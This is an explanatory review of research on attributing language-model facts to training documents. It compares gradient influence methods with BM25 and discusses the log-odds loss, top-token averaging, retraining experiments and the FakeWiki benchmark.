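A gradient method scores a document by averaging the scores of its tokens. Yu and colleagues examined these token scores and found that only a few tokens in each document carry evidence about the fact. Averaging combines their scores with those of hundreds of irrelevant tokens, an effect the paper calls dilution.

The training loss makes dilution worse. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for a token with probability p is −ln p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). The slopes of these two functions with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so

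cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × negative log-odds gradient

Cross-entropy gives the answer token less weight the better the model has learned the fact. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, its score is multiplied by 0.01, while a token with a probability of 0.5 keeps half of its score.

Suppose two documents have 100 tokens each, and only the first teaches the fact. In the first document, the answer token has a log-odds score of 10 and a probability of 0.99, and the other 99 tokens each have a log-odds score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5. In the second, which is unrelated to the fact, every token has a log-odds score of 0.12 and a probability of 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the answer token's score shrinks from 10 to 0.1, while the other tokens' scores are halved, to 0.05 in the first document and 0.06 in the second.

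| Document score | Document with the fact | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Cross-entropy, top 10 tokens | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 0.199 | 0.120 |
| Negative log-odds, top 10 tokens | 1.090 | 0.120 |

Yu and colleagues propose computing the document's gradients from the negative log-odds and averaging only the highest token scores. In one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 with cross-entropy over all tokens. Averaging only the top ten token scores raised recall to 0.30, using the log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

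Token scores were also more sensible with log-odds than with cross-entropy. For one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy scored the names of objects highest and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. Log-odds scored the words for the correct queue highest and ranked the document 12th.

Distractors rank too high partly because averaging over all tokens favours short documents, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while an ordinary document has about 240. With the log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised the mean recall of the gradient dot product from 0.05 to 0.85. TRAK also favours distractors because it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. The model had memorised the documents that taught the facts, so this factor was only 0.007 to 0.009 for them, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for distractors. The factor alone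 was enough to put a distractor first for every question.

Even with these changes, the best gradient method on the sorting rules, EK-FAC, reached an average recall of only 0.55, compared with 1.00 for BM25. TrackStar's recall with distractors rose only from 0.03 to 0.13, perhaps because its scaling of gradients still favours short documents. CATT's version of TrackStar also leaves out two of the original corrections, including the one that uses the queries' gradients. Finally, choosing how many tokens to keep is hard without knowing the right answers.

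### Removing the documents and retraining

Higher recall does not guarantee a better prediction of what happens when documents are missing. The model was trained with cross-entropy, so a log-odds score no longer estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more weight at the end of training. Yu and colleagues therefore tested the log-odds by retraining on FTRACE-TREX:

1. Fine-tune mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences.
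2. Choose 50 facts that the model learned during fine-tuning. The dataset marks 11,522 training examples as stating one of them.
3. Remove the 11,522 examples that a method ranks highest for these facts.
4. Fine-tune the original model again without them, and compare its accuracy on the 50 facts with that of models retrained on all the data, which averaged 86%.

| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy, in points | Share of marked examples removed |
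|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 46 | 28% |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds, top 10 tokens | 23 | 18% |
| BM25 | 15 | 76% |
| All marked examples | 9 | 100% |

Using the log-odds improved all three gradient methods. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, so its effect may depend on how the evidence is spread within a document.

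Most surprisingly, removing every example marked as stating one of the facts caused a drop of only 9 points (last row), a fifth of the drop from removing EK-FAC's choices. Park and colleagues had found something similar in 2023, when only the removal of TRAK's choices changed the model's answers much. They blamed the benchmark for TRAK's low retrieval score. Their TRAK combined ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one, which may explain why the published version did so badly in the later test.

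One reason is that the gradient methods also found examples that teach a general pattern of answers. Removing the examples that EK-FAC with both changes chose lowered accuracy on other facts with the same kind of relation by 14 points, while removing the marked examples lowered it by 1 point. Pretraining may be another reason, because mT5 had already been trained on all of Wikipedia. Fine-tuning may only have brought out facts that the model had partly learned, and other examples of the same relation could be enough to do that.

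### Fabricated encyclopedia articles

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) address the problem of word overlap more directly in *DataDignity*. Their dataset, FakeWiki, has 3,537 made-up Wikipedia-style articles, each with five short questions. They continued pretraining nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and on rewritten versions of them. The task is to find the article that supports a model's answer.

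The dataset includes hard distractors called anti-documents. An anti-document keeps an article's subject, style and much of its wording, but removes or changes the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that matches only the topic should therefore rank it highly. Some test questions are also disguised in one of four ways:

- replacing many of the words with unrelated ones and supplying a key
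- putting the question inside a role-play
- surrounding it with irrelevant text
- asking it indirectly.

This table shows how often the top ten results included a correct article or a rewritten version with the same facts, as a percentage averaged over the nine models. "Best text search" is the best of eleven methods for each model and kind of question.

| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
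|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Replaced words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel is a small network trained to match answers with their sources and to reject anti-documents. Li and colleagues trained it on answers that covered 80% of the articles and tested it on answers that covered the rest. SteerFuse needs no such training. It measures text similarity and also compares the model's internal activations on an article with those on the answer's tokens. Text similarity accounted for about 96% of the gain from combining the two.

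ScoringModel's advantage over text search on disguised questions was largest for some of the bigger models. It was 26.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4 for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models contain more recoverable information about their sources. But most of the gap between the two models comes from text search, which scored 13.7 points lower for Llama (24.2) than for TinyLlama (37.9). ScoringModel scored 10.8 points higher for Llama (51.1) than for TinyLlama (40.3).

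DataDignity does not settle the conflict over BM25, because it tests neither BM25 nor any influence method. Its only word-overlap method, MinHash, found almost nothing, but MinHash compares whole texts, so it is poorly suited to matching a short answer with a long article. The paper also makes no causal claim. A high rank means that an article supports the answer, and nobody retrained the models without particular articles to see whether the answers changed.

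### From invented facts to pretraining

Invented facts have a known source, but the training in these experiments differs from ordinary pretraining. CATT's models trained on the same documents up to 400 times, while Chang and colleagues' model trained on C4 twice. Fine-tuning on CATT also lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9% in the three models tested. CATT's answers are all single tokens, so the benchmark doesn't cover longer responses.

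Heavy repetition pushes the probability of the answer token towards 1, where the log-odds help most. The benefit may be smaller for facts that a model has seen only a few times. But pretraining also shows signs of the same problem. For facts that C4 mentions at least 10,000 times, Chang and colleagues found fewer passages stating the fact among TrackStar's top results. They suspect that the model learned these facts early, which left only small gradients at the end of training. Yet in their tests, gradients of the ordinary loss worked better than the log-odds measure TRAK uses. They attribute TRAK's failure partly to adjusting this measure once per document instead of once per token. Yu and colleagues work token by token, but only on fine-tuned models.

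The passages that lead a model to a fact also probably don't always state it. In tests on C4, BM25 found a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of questions, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. But training the model for one more step on a passage chosen by TrackStar raised the probability of the answer by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for a passage chosen by BM25.

Some of TrackStar's passages supported an answer indirectly. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, one passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name.

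The extra training step is an imperfect test of which passages originally taught the model a fact. If the model has already learned a passage well, the gradient on that passage is small, so another step on it changes the model little, however important the passage was earlier. Removing the passages and pretraining again would avoid this problem but is impractical at this scale.

As models improve, the passages that state a fact and the passages that most influence a model's answer may increasingly be the same. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters at different stages of training. TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often for larger models and after more training. Even for the largest model, though, a training step on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for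 the sentences TrackStar chose.
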